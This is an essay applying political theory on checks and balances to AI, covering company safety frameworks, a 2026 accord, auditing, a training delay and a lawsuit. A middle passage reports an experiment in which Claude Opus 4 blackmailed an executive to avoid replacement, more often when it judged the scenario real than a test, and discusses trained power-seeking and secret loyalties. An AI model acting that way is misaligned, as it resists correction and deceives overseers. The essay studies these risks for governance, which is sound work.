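The grid helps identify who can refuse whom, but the fourth actor, the AI model, fits Madison's scheme poorly because it has no secure means or motive of its own for resisting the others. A company can quickly retrain its model. A model that obeys the company adds to its power instead of balancing it, and if the model resists, the company has lost control of it. The scheme might work if different parties controlled different models, with the legislature's auditors using one that neither the president nor the president's supplier could alter. The balance would then be between groups of people using AI.

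### Would Acton suspect a machine?

An AI model's character comes from training, and giving a finished model control of a bank does not change it. Acton's view that holding power makes people worse therefore cannot be quite right for AI models, which also do not seek personal luxury. Polybius described later generations spoiled by the power they inherited, but a model has no equivalent decline unless developers go on training it while it holds power.

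Other parts of the case against trusting the powerful do apply to AI. Kohr attributed most good behaviour to the fear of retaliation, and a model's good conduct in a test may likewise depend on its being a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional office job, in which a model learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96% of runs. When the researchers told it in a variant to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that it was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers had designed the story to leave few alternatives to blackmail, and the model is long out of date, but a developer still cannot learn how a model behaves with great power by watching it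 when it has little.

Training can also produce something like ambition. Developers reward models for finishing difficult tasks, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with nearly all of them, so a model can learn to seek power without enjoying it. Dominance in people seems to come partly from character and partly from holding office, but in a model it would come from whatever the developer rewarded, which somebody can at least inspect and change.

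Acton's other reason for suspicion was that courts seldom hold the powerful to account. This applies fully to AI models, because nobody can try or imprison a model, and its developer may not notice what it did.

Using many copies of one AI model increases the risk that they will all turn on people at once. If a thousand human governors each have a 1% chance of turning on their subjects in a given year, they will almost never all do so in the same year. A thousand copies of one model might all act the same way in the same situation, so the chance that they all turn could be close to 1%. Replacing a thousand officials with copies of one model therefore creates, in effect, a single ruler, even if the offices stay legally separate. Acton's presumption against the powerful should grow stronger as more copies are used, although his account of why power corrupts does not apply to any one of them.

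### Safeguards that rise with ability

AI companies have written graded rules for themselves, based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. That level required filters on dangerous questions and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

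Safeguards tied to a model's abilities avoid the main defect of compute thresholds, because a small model with a dangerous ability triggers the same safeguards as a large one. But each company sets the ability levels, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but its fines are tiny for companies of that size.

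The frameworks also mainly cover outsiders who misuse a model and models that escape control, and give much less attention to a company's own leaders. Forethought recommends security that stops even senior executives from tampering with a model, and rules that forbid models to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Its researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards while seizing power. They hope leaders will agree to the safeguards early, while no leader knows who would win the most power, which is close to Buchanan and Tullock's argument about choosing a voting rule.

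### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes it as a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. He complains that it turned self-regulation into state policy in the same fortnight that OpenAI confirmed its agents had got into the websites of two American government agencies.

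The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are set.

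Outside auditors are better than none, but it matters a great deal who hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI could be audited the same way, with the six companies paying into a fund and the government assigning the auditors at random. The auditors would still need to report to someone who could stop a company, and for the largest part of the danger that should not be the president alone.

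### Six weeks, or two to three days

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

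In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of its length. That is roughly what one would expect when one company pauses one activity while its researchers and rivals carry on. The estimate would be very different if all the leading companies stopped together, but none of them can make the others stop.

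Anthropic's measures against one kind of danger can worsen the other. A delay by a company that is ahead narrows its lead, which Cotra should welcome. But withholding new models from the public while still using them internally widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, which her first rule would forbid. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding them, which makes the gap hard to object to.

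### The lawsuit and the compact

A court could impose a halt on AI development that a company cannot reverse. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), in Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

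The suit asks the court to act before the harm occurs, which is sensible where the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. But the judges would have to stretch consumer law a long way, and an order would bind only the companies in the case. If nonplus is right that an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two most likely routes to rule by a few, stopping only American companies could increase that risk while reducing others.

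Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. The G20 has an advantage over a pact among allies because it includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements.

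Human control is also only part of what the compact would need to secure. In every case in nonplus's 23%, fewer than 25 people control the AI, and it does what they intend. Independent checks could help with that if the people carrying them out did not answer to the same small group.
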